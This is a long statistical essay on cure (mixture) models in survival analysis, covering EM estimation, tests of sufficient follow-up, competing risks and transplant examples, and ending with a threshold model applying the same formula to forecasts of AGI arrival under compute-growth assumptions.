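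The model assumes that nobody relapses after a certain time. Linero and colleagues set this at 115 months, just after the last event in the data, so they count everyone still disease-free at that point as cured. This is justified only if follow-up was long enough. They can calculate the components without monotonicity, but they need it to connect the latency component with a delay in the always-uncured.

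Selection could still hide an effect on timing, though probably not a very large one. Suppose 30% of patients are uncured on paclitaxel and 26.1% on the combination, and the combination cures everyone whom paclitaxel would cure. Then the combination would have cured 13% of the uncured patients on paclitaxel. If those patients relapse 20 months later than the others, they raise the mean time to relapse among the uncured on paclitaxel by 2.6 months. This would hide a drug effect that delayed the other patients' relapses by the same amount. The latency estimate is also uncertain, so the trial doesn't show that the two regimens have the same effect on timing.

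### Ventilation after abdominal surgery

Torrini and colleagues estimate the always-uncured effect in a French randomized trial of 293 patients who had breathing failure after abdominal surgery. Doctors gave 148 of them non-invasive ventilation, which supports breathing without a tube in the windpipe, and 145 standard oxygen therapy. The event is death or the need to put a breathing tube back in, whichever comes first, within 30 days. "Cured" means only that a patient gets through this episode, and Torrini and colleagues count everyone who leaves hospital without an event as cured.

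Their main model assumes that ventilation harms nobody. It estimates that 52% of patients are always-cured, 42% always-uncured and 6% protected. The next table gives the main estimates with 95% intervals, alongside those from a model that allows for harmed patients.

| Estimate | Nobody harmed | Harm allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in cured share | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.13) | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.12) |
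| Delay in the always-uncured, over 30 days | 1.20 days (−0.64 to 3.02) | 1.08 days (−0.93 to 3.13) |
| Gain for all except the always-cured, over 30 days | 3.85 days (1.14 to 7.29) | 2.21 days (−1.71 to 6.24) |

The main model gives a 91% probability that ventilation delays the event in the always-uncured. This suggests a delay, but the interval also includes zero delay and a slight acceleration. The estimate hardly changes when the model allows for harm.

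The effect on cure depends more on the assumption that ventilation harms nobody. Under that assumption, the difference in cured share equals the protected share, which cannot be negative, so the interval from 0.01 to 0.13 would exclude zero whatever the data. When the model allows for harm, the estimate halves, the interval includes zero, and the probability that ventilation increases the cured share is 77%. Torrini and colleagues find the assumption reasonable because doctors don't generally expect ventilation to do worse than oxygen, but acknowledge that some patients may not tolerate ventilation. They describe their conclusions as quite robust to dropping the assumption, which is fair for the delay but much less so for the claim that ventilation prevents events.

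The third row of the table gives an effect that Torrini and colleagues introduce, the average gain among patients whom at least one of the treatments would fail to cure. This average again combines prevention and delay, but it excludes patients whom either treatment would cure. By the main model's estimates, roughly three-quarters of the gain comes from the small protected group, whose members gain about 22 days each.

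The separation of the groups also depends on the model for event times. Only two of the twelve patient traits, blood acidity and a measure of blood oxygen, are continuous, so the proof that the data can separate the groups doesn't cover this trial. Without the information from hospital discharge, the interval for the delay is more than twice as wide, running from −1.94 to 6.27 days. But this gain in precision from the discharge information relies on discharged patients having no event at home before day 30.

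### Whether the always-uncured are a useful group

Critics object that an effect in a group nobody can identify is of little use. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* cites Stensrud and Dukes's complaint that a doctor choosing a treatment can't observe which group the patient belongs to, and adds that estimating effects in such groups takes strong assumptions. The paper instead recommends studying the effect of treatment assignment in the whole population. Zhou and colleagues take no side, reporting that some statisticians would replace these groups with mediation analysis, which traces an effect through intermediate steps, while others think the groups can add clinical insight to a trial's overall result.

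The objection is strongest when the question is whom to treat. A doctor who has to choose one treatment for all patients can compare the two arms' full survival curves. Randomization makes that comparison fair without any assumption about hidden groups. But the curves can't show whether a drug slows the disease in patients it fails to cure, which a researcher studying how the drug works may want to know.

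Torrini and colleagues hope that recorded traits will help doctors recognize the groups. In the ventilation trial, 33% of the always-uncured had a high score for severity of illness, compared with 15% of the always-cured. Doctors would most want to find the protected patients, but the model provides little information about them. It estimates that 54% of them are men, with an interval from 22% to 81%.

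## Telling an unlikely event from a slow one in incomplete data

A cure model uses the timing of the observed events to estimate how many of the censored cases are cured. If follow-up is short, a model in which few cases have the event but have it early can fit about as well as one in which many have it late.

### The likelihood and the EM algorithm

Analysts usually fit cure models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the p and S_u(t) that make the observed data most probable. A case that has the event at time t contributes the density p·f_u(t) to the likelihood, and a case censored at time t contributes the survival probability 1 − p + p·S_u(t). The likelihood is the product of these contributions.

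Suppose a clinic follows 100 patients for two years each. Forty relapse, after 0.8 years on average, and sixty do not. If susceptible patients relapse at a constant rate λ, the likelihood is

L = (pλ)^40 × exp(−32λ) × [1 − p + p·exp(−2λ)]^60

where 32 is the sum of the forty relapse times in years.

Finding the best p and λ would be easy if the clinic knew which of the sixty patients were cured. The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm replaces this missing knowledge with a probability like those calculated earlier for the pump seals, the chance that a case still event-free at time t will have the event later:

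w = p·S_u(t) / (1 − p + p·S_u(t))

Suppose the clinic first guesses that p is 0.5 and that half of the remaining susceptible patients relapse each year. Then S_u(2) is 0.25 and w is 0.125/0.625, or 0.2, so the sixty relapse-free patients count as 12 susceptible and 48 cured. Adding the forty who relapsed makes 52 susceptible patients out of 100, so the new p is 0.52. The new rate is the 40 relapses divided by the time susceptible patients spent at risk, which is 32 years for those who relapsed plus 12 × 2 years for the others. This gives 40/56, or 0.71 a year. With these values w becomes 0.206, and the clinic repeats both steps until the estimates settle at p = 0.565 and a rate of 0.615 a year.

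With these final estimates, w falls from 57% at the start to 41% after one year and 28% after two. A patient still relapse-free after five years would have a 6% chance of relapsing later.

When the model includes patients' characteristics, each censored patient has a different w. Sy and Taylor's version uses w as a fractional outcome in the logistic regression and as the patient's weight in the Cox regression. Unlike an ordinary Cox regression, a cure model can't estimate its coefficients without estimating the baseline survival curve, because w depends on S_u(t). An error in estimating when events happen therefore changes the estimated number of cured patients.

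### Why short follow-up leaves p uncertain

The next table compares the clinic's best fit with two alternatives, one with a lower p and one in which nobody is cured. The last column gives each one's likelihood as a fraction of the maximum.

| Ever relapse (p) | Median time, susceptible patients | Relapsed by year 1 | By year 2 | By year 10 | Chance of later relapse if relapse-free at year 2 | Relative likelihood |
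|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.8 years | 25% | 37% | 45% | 13% | 0.58 |
| 57% | 1.1 years | 26% | 40% | 56% | 28% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 2.6 years | 23% | 41% | 93% | 100% | 0.45 |

The three models give nearly the same results for the first two years, then diverge. Their likelihoods differ far too little to rule any of them out, and the usual 95% interval for p runs from about 38% to 100%. Maller and colleagues call this "near non-identifiability", in which the likelihood is nearly flat and p = 1 is hard to distinguish from p < 1.

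With many more patients, the clinic could tell these three models apart, but only because all three assume a constant relapse rate. Without an assumption about the shape of S_u(t), more patients would not help. If F(t) is the share of patients who have relapsed by time t, then any p from 40% to 100% fits the first two years exactly, with S_u(t) = 1 − F(t)/p. At p = 80%, for example, half of the susceptible patients have relapsed by year two and the other half will relapse later, which the clinic cannot check because it has no observations after year two.

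Under several theorems, the data determine p and S_u(t), but these theorems assume more than a finite study can provide. According to Mudunkotuwa and colleagues' account of 2014 work by Hanin and Huang, two different versions of the model cannot produce the same population curve at every time from zero onwards if latency follows a Weibull, lognormal or other common distribution. With Cox regression and an unspecified baseline, the proof typically also needs factors that distinguish the cure part from the latency part. Both results concern the whole curve, including the part after a study ends. Li, Taylor and Sy showed in 2001 that the model is identifiable when latency has a parametric form, under regularity conditions. Maller and colleagues add that in practice a model with logistic incidence and some structure for latency causes no difficulty if follow-up is sufficient.

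Follow-up is sufficient, in the strict sense, if the latest time at which a susceptible case can have the event is no later than the latest time at which observation can end. The plateau of the Kaplan–Meier curve approaches the true cured fraction as the sample grows only if this condition holds. *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models* (Musta, Patilea and Van Keilegom, 2022) lists the conditions for the logistic–Cox model. Every type of patient must have some chance of being cured and some of being susceptible. There must be a latest possible event time, and nearly every type of patient must have some chance of remaining under observation beyond it. The factors must vary between patients and not duplicate one another.

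Most common latency distributions have no latest event time, so they break this condition. With a constant rate, or a Weibull or lognormal distribution, an event always remains possible, however unlikely. In *No cure for cure models*, published in September 2026, Putter and Andersen object that a latest event time is unnatural, because the hazard would have to rise towards infinity before it. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, propose a looser standard, in which follow-up is "practically" sufficient if, say, fewer than 1% of susceptible cases would have the event after it ends. The error in p is then less than 1% of p. This standard is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how slow the events are. The clinic needs to follow patients for 7.5 years if its best fit is right, but for 17.5 years if everyone eventually relapses,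 as in the table's last row.

### The zero-tail constraint

Sy and Taylor deal with the missing tail by setting S_u(t) to zero after the last observed event, so every case censored after that point has a weight of zero and counts as cured. They found that the likelihood had a clear peak with this constraint but was sometimes badly behaved without it, especially for the incidence coefficients, even with sufficient follow-up. In most of their simulated datasets, the constrained and unconstrained estimates were identical. Where they differed, the unconstrained estimates were sometimes quite unstable.

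The constraint makes the estimates stable by assuming that no late events will occur. For the clinic, it would give p = 40%, the share who have relapsed so far, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 50%. That interval reflects uncertainty about relapses in the first two years but not about later ones. Sy and Taylor justify the constraint by saying they would use the model only when a cured group clearly exists and follow-up extends well beyond most events.

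Their simulations largely satisfied these conditions. They followed cases for up to ten time units, by which time more than 99% of susceptible cases would have had the event. Even so, when many cases dropped out early, the standard errors of the incidence coefficients were much too small. A narrow confidence interval for an odds ratio is therefore weak evidence of precision if many patients left the study while events were still occurring.

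### Tests of sufficient follow-up

The best-known tests compare the length of the plateau with the pace of events before it. In Maller and Zhou's Qn test, the analyst measures the time from the last event to the end of the longest follow-up, then counts the events in a window of the same length ending at the last event. If that window contains many events, an equally long period without any suggests that events have stopped. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues apply the test to 261 patients with acute myeloid leukemia. The last event came at 4.6 years and the longest follow-up was 7.3 years, so the plateau lasts 2.7 years. The 2.7 years up to the last event contain 19 events, above the critical value of about 9.4, so follow-up is sufficient by this test.

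They also use RECeUS, a procedure by Selukar and Othus. It first checks whether a cure model fits better than an ordinary one, then divides the fitted S_u at the end of follow-up by the fitted S. A cure model counts as appropriate if this ratio is below 0.05 and the cured fraction is above 2.5%. In the leukemia data, the ratio is 0.006 and the cured fraction is 32%. For the clinic's best fit, the ratio would be 0.49. RECeUS does not require a latest event time, but its result depends on the fitted latency curve.

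The Qn test finds follow-up sufficient too often. In *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2023) simulated studies that all ended too early. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find follow-up sufficient in at most 5% of such studies, but the Qn test did so in 15% to 21% of those with the longest follow-up. These errors would do little harm, because only about 3% of susceptible cases had not yet had the event. With the shortest follow-up, the error rate was 9% to 11%, but about 21% of susceptible cases had not yet had the event, so the plateau would have been well above the true cured fraction.

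Xie and colleagues instead take sufficient follow-up as the null hypothesis and look for evidence against it by comparing the Kaplan–Meier plateau with an extrapolation beyond it. In records of 8,618 Black women with breast cancer, the estimated share who will die of the disease is 34% from the plateau and 42% from the extrapolation. The test narrowly rejects sufficient follow-up (p = 0.046). But a failure to reject is only weak evidence that follow-up is sufficient. In simulations with exponential event times and 30% cured, the test detected insufficient follow-up in only about a fifth of datasets with 400 or 800 cases, although 14% of susceptible cases had not yet had the event.

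Yuen and Musta instead estimate how fast events are still occurring when the study ends. They consider follow-up practically sufficient if this rate is low enough, and in their simulations the better of their two versions made fewer errors than the older tests. But the analyst has to choose a time after which events are practically impossible, and the result can depend on that choice. In records of 1,233 breast cancer patients with up to 29 years of follow-up, the follow-up is insufficient at the 1% standard. At a looser standard of 2.5%, it is sufficient if deaths from breast cancer practically cease after 30 years and insufficient if they cease after 40. The analyst has to use medical knowledge about late deaths to choose between 30 and 40 years.

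Longer follow-up can also weaken the case for a cure model. Yuen and Musta applied an older version of Maller and Zhou's test to the same records, cut off at different times. The test indicated that follow-up was sufficient at 200 and 220 months, insufficient from 240 to 300, sufficient at 320, and insufficient at 340 and 347. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found a similar reversal in a trial of 48 patients who received blood stem cell transplants. The data supported a cure model when cut off at one year, but the full data, with up to 1.6 years of follow-up, gave little support for one. The trial actively monitored patients for only one year, so differences in reporting after that may explain the change.

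Comparing groups is harder still, because follow-up may be long enough for one group and too short for another. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) finds that requiring every group to pass a separate test makes it too hard to conclude that follow-up is sufficient, and proposes a joint test instead. The usual tests also don't estimate how much longer a study should continue, which *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) tries to do.

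These errors affect results that doctors and health agencies use. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite Othus and colleagues, who fitted cure models to six cancer trials at two lengths of follow-up. Estimates of mean survival sometimes changed substantially, and nobody could have predicted from the earlier data whether they would rise or fall.

### Plateaus without any cure

Putter and Andersen show how misleading these methods can be. They simulated two groups of 2,500 cases with the same distribution of event times. The hazard rises and falls regularly, nearly reaching zero at about times 2.5, 6.5, 10.5 and so on. Everyone eventually has the event, so the true cured fraction is zero in both groups.

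Putter and Andersen first ended each case's follow-up at a random time between 2 and 3, when hardly any events occur. The Kaplan–Meier curves leveled off at about 55%. Maller and Zhou's tests gave strong evidence of a cured fraction and of sufficient follow-up in both groups, and a fitted cure model put the cured fractions at 56.0% and 53.9%. They then moved the end of follow-up to between 6 and 7. The curves leveled off at about 25%, the tests again supported the plateaus, and the fitted cured fractions were 25.3% and 24.8%. If follow-up lasted until the next quiet period, the plateau would be at about 11%.

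| End of follow-up | Fitted cured fraction, group 1 | Fitted cured fraction, group 2 | True cured fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 2 and 3 | 56.0% | 53.9% | 0% |
| Between 6 and 7 | 25.3% | 24.8% | 0% |

The tests fail because they can detect whether events have stopped but not whether they will start again. On the first plateau, the fitted model gives an event-free case a weight w close to zero, although the true chance of a later event is 100%. A larger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Yuen and Musta's test cannot be relied on here either, because it assumes that the density of event times does not rise again in the tail.

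Putter and Andersen concede that this survival curve looks contrived. But they point to two recent cancer trials whose curves fall in steps because doctors checked for progression only at scheduled visits. Visits tend to become less frequent late in a trial, and a long gap between them can look like a plateau even if the cancers are progressing steadily. Analysts can reduce this problem with methods that treat each event as having occurred at some point between two visits. But no method can correct for a real pause in the events if the study ends during it.

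### An odds ratio that seems to reverse

Putter and Andersen's other argument concerns the proportional hazards assumption that a factor multiplies the hazard of susceptible cases by the same amount at all times. They construct two models for a pair of groups, which can stand for untreated and treated patients. In both models, half of the untreated patients are cured and the rest have a constant hazard of 1.

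In the first model, two-thirds of the treated patients are cured and the rest have a constant hazard of 2. The odds of cure are 1 without treatment and 2 with it, so the odds ratio for cure is 2. In the second model, only one-third of the treated patients count as cured, and the others have a hazard of 2/(1 + e^(2t)), which starts at 1 and falls quickly toward zero. The odds ratio is now 1/2, so treatment seems to make cure less likely. The two models imply identical survival curves, so no data could distinguish them.

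The reversal depends on who counts as cured. Adding up the fading hazard gives the survival function of the supposedly uncured treated patients in the second model:

S_u(t) = (1 + e^(−2t)) / 2

This falls to 1/2 and not to zero, so half of these patients never have the event. The survival curve for all treated patients is

S(t) = 1/3 + 2/3 × (1 + e^(−2t))/2 = 2/3 + 1/3 × e^(−2t)

which is the same as in the first model. In both models, two-thirds of treated patients never have the event, and the true odds ratio for never having it is 2. The second model breaks the requirement, introduced with the mixture formula, that S_u(t) fall to zero. Putter and Andersen state this requirement themselves, and their formula for the never-fraction when it fails also gives 2/3.

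The same problem affects the simulation that accompanies the argument. Putter and Andersen generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases in each of six settings. In the first setting, the treated patients who are not cured have a constant hazard of 2, and over the next five this hazard gradually changes into the fading one. The labeled odds ratio for cure stays at 1/2 throughout, but the average estimate (on the logarithmic scale) from a standard cure model rises to 2. Putter and Andersen regard this as bias, but in every setting after the first, some of the "uncured" never have the event. If we count them as cured, the true odds ratio also rises from 1/2 to 2, passing 1 at about the fourth setting. So at both ends of the range, the standard model correctly estimates the chance of never having the event.

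Suppose instead that follow-up ends at time 5, and that the uncured treated patients in the second model later start having events again until all of them have had one. S_u(t) now falls to zero, one-third of treated patients are truly cured, and the odds ratio is 1/2. Up to time 5, however, the data are exactly what a model with an odds ratio of 2 would produce. An analyst would see an almost perfectly flat plateau at two-thirds and conclude that treatment cures more patients, when it actually cures fewer. Follow-up is again insufficient, because half of the susceptible treated patients have not yet had the event by time 5.

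Even with sufficient follow-up, departures from proportional hazards can distort the coefficients. In a comparison of two large groups, an analyst can avoid the assumption by reading the cured fractions off the two plateaus. With many factors, or continuous ones such as age, few patients share the same values, so the analyst has to rely more on the model, and an error in its latency part can bias the incidence estimates. Musta and colleagues use an initial fit to find patients with similar predicted chances of cure, estimate the cured fraction among them from a Kaplan–Meier-type plateau, and fit the logistic regression to those fractions. In their simulations, the resulting estimates were more accurate than those from the usual algorithm and less sensitive to errors in the latency model. But the method still takes the cured fraction from a plateau, so it needs sufficient follow-up as much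 as the standard method does.

### When a plateau is good evidence of cure

Sy and Taylor defend cure models but don't recommend them for every survival curve with a plateau. They ask for good biological and empirical evidence that a cured group exists, along with long follow-up, a large sample, and few patients lost during the period when events can occur. They count a long, stable plateau with many censored cases as empirical evidence of a cured group.

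Putter and Andersen's simulated data meet most of the statistical conditions. The samples are large, nobody leaves before the quiet period, and the plateaus pass the standard tests. Follow-up looks long enough but is too short, because the hazard rises again soon after it ends. An analyst could learn this only from information outside the data.

Besides a biological reason to expect cure, the analyst needs a reason to think that susceptible cases have their events before follow-up ends. Sy and Taylor have both for tonsil cancer, because they also expect most or all recurrences to come within a known period. In Yuen and Musta's breast cancer records, the last recorded death from the disease came after 341 months and follow-up ended at 347. Treatment may well have cured many of these women, but a six-month plateau after more than 28 years of deaths is poor evidence of how many.

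In practice, the evidence for such assumptions often comes from expert opinion. *Modeling cure within health economic models* (2026) reviewed health agencies' appraisals of treatments and found that clinical experts had validated the assumption of cure in 95% of them. Only 61% also cited published literature, and 53% relied on earlier appraisals. Expert opinion adds independent evidence if it draws on longer follow-up of similar patients or on knowledge of how the disease returns, but not if the experts judge from the same plateau as the statisticians.

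Measuring susceptibility directly would be better still. The pump maker could inspect the surviving seals for casting flaws instead of waiting to see which ones fail. If only sound seals remained, and the maker knew that sound seals do not wear, a flat curve would be strong evidence that failures had ended. Doctors can rarely examine patients so conclusively. The clinic's firm result is therefore that 40% of its 100 patients relapsed within two years. Without outside knowledge of late relapses, it should report a range of values for the share who will ever relapse, with the timing assumption behind each.

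## Events that never happen because something else happens first

A pump seal may never fail because it has no flaw, or because the factory scraps the pump first. Similarly, a leukemia patient who dies of an infection while in remission will never relapse, even if treatment left some cancer cells alive. Scrapping and death are competing events here, because they prevent the event of interest from happening afterwards. The basic cure model assumes that any subject that never has the event was immune from the start. If competing events are common, that assumption can change both the estimated probability of the event and what that probability means.

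### How a slower event becomes a less likely one

*Competing risks and the clinical community* describes the two hazards as forces that draw a person out of one starting state into one of two end states. Let a be the hazard of the event and b the hazard of the competing event, both constant. The chance that neither has happened by time s is exp(−(a + b)s). The chance that the event has happened by time t, its cumulative incidence, adds up the event's hazard multiplied by this chance over every earlier moment. *Predictors of competing mortality to invasive breast cancer incidence* gives the general formula, which here becomes

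I(t) = ∫₀ᵗ a·exp(−(a + b)s) ds = a/(a + b) × [1 − exp(−(a + b)t)]

As t grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the probability that the event ever happens is a/(a + b), and the odds are a/b. The bracket is the distribution of event times among cases that have the event, and the average of those times is 1/(a + b).

The table applies this to a factory that scraps pumps at a rate of 0.05 a year. The pumps' seals fail at a rate of 0.10 a year, and none of them are immune to failure.

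| Change | a | b | Seal ever fails | Average time to failure, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% | 6.7 years |
| Seals fail at half the rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 10 years |
| Factory scraps pumps at twice the rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 5 years |
| Both rates halve | 0.05 | 0.025 | 67% | 13.3 years |
| Factory never scraps pumps | 0.10 | 0 | 100% | 10 years |

Although better seals only slow failures, they reduce the share of seals that ever fail from 67% to 50%, because more pumps are scrapped with the seal intact. This holds even if the hazards vary over time. Whenever a factor lowers the event's hazard without changing the competing hazard, more cases remain exposed to the competing event, and more of them have it first. Similarly, if people who think a ban or a catastrophe might prevent AGI come to expect slower progress, they have a reason to lower their estimate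 of the chance that AGI ever arrives.

A cure model fitted to these cumulative incidences would show two effects of the better seals. The odds ratio for ever failing would be 0.5, and the conditional hazard ratio would be 0.67, since a + b falls from 0.15 to 0.10. Both effects come from a single change in the failure rate, so effects in both parts of a cure model don't prove that a factor works in two ways. Faster scrapping with the same seals would also affect both parts of the model, making failures rarer and earlier.

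### With and without the competing event

If an analyst treats scrapped pumps as censored, the Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of seals that would fail if the factory never scrapped a pump. That share is 63% by year ten, 86% by year twenty, and eventually 100%. In the actual factory, the corresponding shares are 52%, 63%, and 67%.

Someone choosing a seal for a pump that will run indefinitely needs the higher figures, while someone ordering spare parts for this factory needs the lower ones. Only the higher figures require assuming that scrapping is unrelated to how soon a seal would have failed. If the factory tends to scrap pumps with worn seals, the Kaplan–Meier curve will understate how many seals would fail without scrapping. We can't detect this from the failure and scrapping times, because we see only whichever event came first for each pump.

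The subdistribution hazard matches the actual-world probability. It is the rate of the event among all cases that haven't had it, including those that have already had the competing event. Dead patients, for example, stay in the group counted as at risk of relapse, even though they can't relapse. Muñoz and Ng (2026), in *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology [Letter]*, say this makes sense if we think of the competing event as conferring "cure", or immunity, from the event of interest. The dead patients then have the same role as cured patients in a cure model.

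Unlike the subdistribution hazard, the ordinary hazard counts only cases still in the starting state. When the factory doubles its scrapping rate, the ratio of the ordinary hazards stays at 1, because intact seals fail as fast as before, but the ratio of the subdistribution hazards starts at 1 and falls to about 0.5 by year ten. Muñoz and Ng criticize a comparison of people with and without blood clots in the veins that reported constant ratios of both kinds for major cardiovascular events, 2.09 for the ordinary hazards and 1.48 for the subdistribution hazards. These ratios can't both be constant, because the two kinds of ratio are always equal at time zero.

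### Leukemia patients after a transplant

Besides the simulated plateaus described earlier, Putter and Andersen's main objection to cure models in medicine concerns competing events. They argue that "cure" is the absence of an event, and that analysts should ask what happens to the patient instead of that event. Their example in *No cure for cure models* is 1,406 patients who had bone marrow transplants for acute myeloid leukemia, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died in remission. They compare the 836 patients over 30 with the 570 younger ones.

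The first analysis censors the deaths in remission, as an ordinary cure model does. The Kaplan–Meier curves for relapse level off after about ten years, at 84.7% for the younger patients and 86.6% for the older ones. A cure model estimates that 84.0% of the younger patients and 87.0% of the older ones are cured. The difference isn't statistically significant, but if anything it suggests that older patients are cured more often.

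When Putter and Andersen analyze death in remission as an outcome, the age groups differ mainly in their death rates. Older patients die in remission at about 2.2 times the rate of younger patients (95% interval 1.7 to 2.8; log hazard ratio 0.774, standard error 0.124). Older patients' estimated relapse rate while alive and in remission is about 18% lower, but this difference is not statistically significant. Putter and Andersen conclude that older patients are not cured more often but tend to die in remission.

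The evidence for the higher death rate is strong, but that rate alone doesn't explain why the cure model estimates more cures among older patients. If the deaths were unrelated to relapse, censoring them would not change the plateau, however many there were. The higher plateau is consistent with the lower relapse rate, which also appears in the competing risks analysis. So the two analyses give similar results for how age is related to relapse among patients who are still alive. The cure model's remaining 16% and 13% are the chances of relapse if nobody died in remission. Putter and Andersen show that these figures are higher than the patients' actual chances of relapse.

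The estimates are uncertain even for that imaginary world. About 11% of the patients relapsed during follow-up and 24% died in remission. Without those deaths, the share who relapsed in the same period could have been anywhere from 11%, if none of the patients who died would have relapsed, to 35%, if all of them would have. This range leaves aside patients whose follow-up ended early. A second software package also gave quite different cure estimates, which Putter and Andersen considered unreliable.

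### Models with both immunity and competing events

Statisticians have combined cure and competing events in one model since at least 1984, when Greenhouse and Wolfe published a model in which a patient can be cured of a disease and still die of something else. Of the 26 papers on such models reviewed in *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, eight define cure as immunity to one event, and eighteen define it as immunity to every event in the model.

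*Vertical modeling* (Nicolaie, Taylor and Legrand, 2018) uses the broader definition. Its model estimates whether any event will happen, when, and of which type. The paper applies the model to 205 patients who had surgery for melanoma, of whom 57 died of melanoma and 14 of other causes. A cured patient in this model would never die of melanoma or any other cause, which is literally impossible. The curve levels off about ten years after surgery, but the longest follow-up was only fifteen years. The broader definition suits a machine that may be immune to all the faults under study, but the narrower one makes more sense for patients, who will all die of something. Nicolaie and colleagues say they are adapting their method to the narrower definition.

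Their results also show that estimating separate effects on incidence and latency can reduce precision. In a model without a cured group, ulceration of the tumor clearly raises the hazard of death, with a coefficient of 0.98 and a standard error of 0.26. When the model separates the two effects, the coefficients are 0.95 for incidence (standard error 0.64) and 0.87 for latency (0.50), and neither is statistically significant.

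Jiang, van Tinteren and Fiocco (2024), in *A general approach to fitting multistate cure models*, use the narrower definition for 2,279 patients who had transplants for acute lymphoid leukemia. Cure means that the patient will not relapse, but both cured and uncured patients can die. Of these patients, 370 relapsed and 533 died without relapsing, so we can't tell whether those 533 were cured. One of them had a serious transplant complication on day 60 and died on day 143. The algorithm calculates how probable that course would be for a cured patient and for an uncured one, then combines these probabilities with the estimated chance of cure at the start. The patient counts as partly cured and partly uncured, as a censored case does in the basic model. *Joint modelling of colorectal cancer recurrence and death after resection* applies a similar model to 283 patients.

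We can answer both questions with a model of this kind. If a share c of patients is immune to relapse from the start, the remaining 1 − c would eventually relapse in a world without other deaths. With other deaths, the share who relapse is (1 − c) × a/(a + b), where a is the relapse rate for patients who are not immune and b is the death rate. This formula assumes that the two hazards are constant and independent, and that everyone has the same death rate. The next table uses a = 0.10 and b = 0.05 per year.

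| Treatment | Immune to relapse | Would relapse if nobody died first | Relapse in the actual world | Not immune, but die first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Halves the relapse rate | 40% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Raises the immune share to 55% | 55% | 45% | 30% | 15% |

Both treatments prevent the same number of actual relapses, but only the one in the last row cures anyone. The other postpones relapses, some of which never occur because the patient dies in remission first. If transplants became safer and fewer patients died in remission, more of these postponed relapses would occur.

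*Competing-Risk Cure Models* analyzes data on 137 transplant patients. The difference between patients with high-risk acute myeloid leukemia and the others comes mainly from relapse, unlike the age difference in Putter and Andersen's data. If nobody died before relapse, an estimated 42% of the high-risk group would never relapse, compared with 72% of the others. If nobody relapsed, an estimated 60% or so of each group would avoid death before relapse. These figures are extrapolations, because the model assumes that relapse and death are independent and half of the patients had an event or left observation within 1.3 years.

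Putter and Andersen accept that a model in which cured patients can still die answers some of their criticism. They still prefer an ordinary competing risks analysis, which can identify patients with a low rate of relapse without assuming that any of them will never relapse. They also expect these models to share a problem described earlier, that a factor's estimated effect on cure can be wrong if its effect on the hazard of uncured patients changes over time. Their advice is sound for a patient who wants to know the chance of relapse within ten years, but a competing risks analysis doesn't show whether a treatment eradicated the disease in patients who died of something else.

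Leaving a cured group out of a model can also distort predictions for the actual world. Nicolaie and colleagues simulated 10,000 studies of 500 cases with a cured group and two competing events. A standard regression without a cured group understated the two-year risk of the more common event by 2.6 percentage points on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true risk only 83% of the time. With a cured group in the model, the error was about 0.1 points and the intervals contained the true risk 95% of the time. The comparison favors the cure model because the data were simulated from it. An analyst with large groups could avoid the problem by estimating each group's cumulative incidence without a regression.

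### Immunity that develops during follow-up

In Bladt and Yslas's model, a patient can also become immune after the start, for example if the immune system destroys the last cancer cells. In the simplest version, patients relapse at rate a and become immune at rate b, so a/(a + b) is again the share who ever relapse. But doctors can't record when a patient becomes immune, as they can with a death. Deaths from other causes still count as censoring, so a/(a + b) is the share who would relapse if no one died of other causes.

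If patients relapse at a rate of 0.10 a year and become immune at a rate of 0.05, 67% of them relapse. A basic cure model in which 67% are susceptible from the start and relapse at a rate of 0.15 gives exactly the same curve, so relapse times alone can't show which model is right. Bladt and Yslas's general result implies that every model of this kind has an equivalent in which immunity is fixed at the start. They fit their model to data from 91 leukemia patients and estimate that 26% of those who received a donor's marrow were cured, compared with 20% of those who received their own. The model fits better than three simpler cure models, but this is evidence about the shape of the curve, not about when patients became immune.

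The two explanations predict different results from a drug that blocks all relapses for five years and then stops working. If immunity is fixed at the start, 67% of patients will still relapse, but later. If patients keep becoming immune at a rate of 0.05 a year while they take the drug, 22% will be immune when it stops working, and only 52% will ever relapse.

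## Doubts about whether AGI is feasible and doubts about compute growth

Analysts can observe many patients, prisoners or pumps, count how many have the event, and estimate the share that never will. AGI can arrive for the first time at most once, so if we apply the two-part formula to it, p is the probability that a forecaster gives to AGI ever arriving. The forecaster's assumptions take the place of factors such as age or tumor stage.

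Many of the disputed assumptions concern compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that this growth explains a significant part of AI's improvement. A skeptic can doubt that any amount of compute will produce AGI, or that compute will grow fast enough to produce it soon.

### A threshold model

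Suppose a forecaster gives probability q to the possibility that no amount of compute is enough for AGI. Otherwise, AGI arrives as soon as compute reaches a required level, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten factors of ten, from today's level to ten billion times as much. If compute has grown by G(t) factors of ten after t years, then

P(AGI by year t) = (1 − q) × G(t)/10

until G(t) reaches 10. This is the mixture formula again, with p = 1 − q and S_u(t) = 1 − G(t)/10. To keep the example simple, algorithms do not improve.

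A baseline forecaster sets q at 0.2 and expects compute to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. A feasibility doubter accepts that growth rate but sets q at 0.6. A growth doubter keeps q at 0.2 but halves the growth rate. A ceiling doubter accepts both baseline numbers but expects compute to stop growing for good after ten years.

| Forecaster | By year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 40 | Ever | Median arrival, if AGI arrives |
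|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Year 10 |
| Feasibility doubter | 10% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | Year 10 |
| Growth doubter | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% | Year 20 |
| Ceiling doubter | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | Year 5 |

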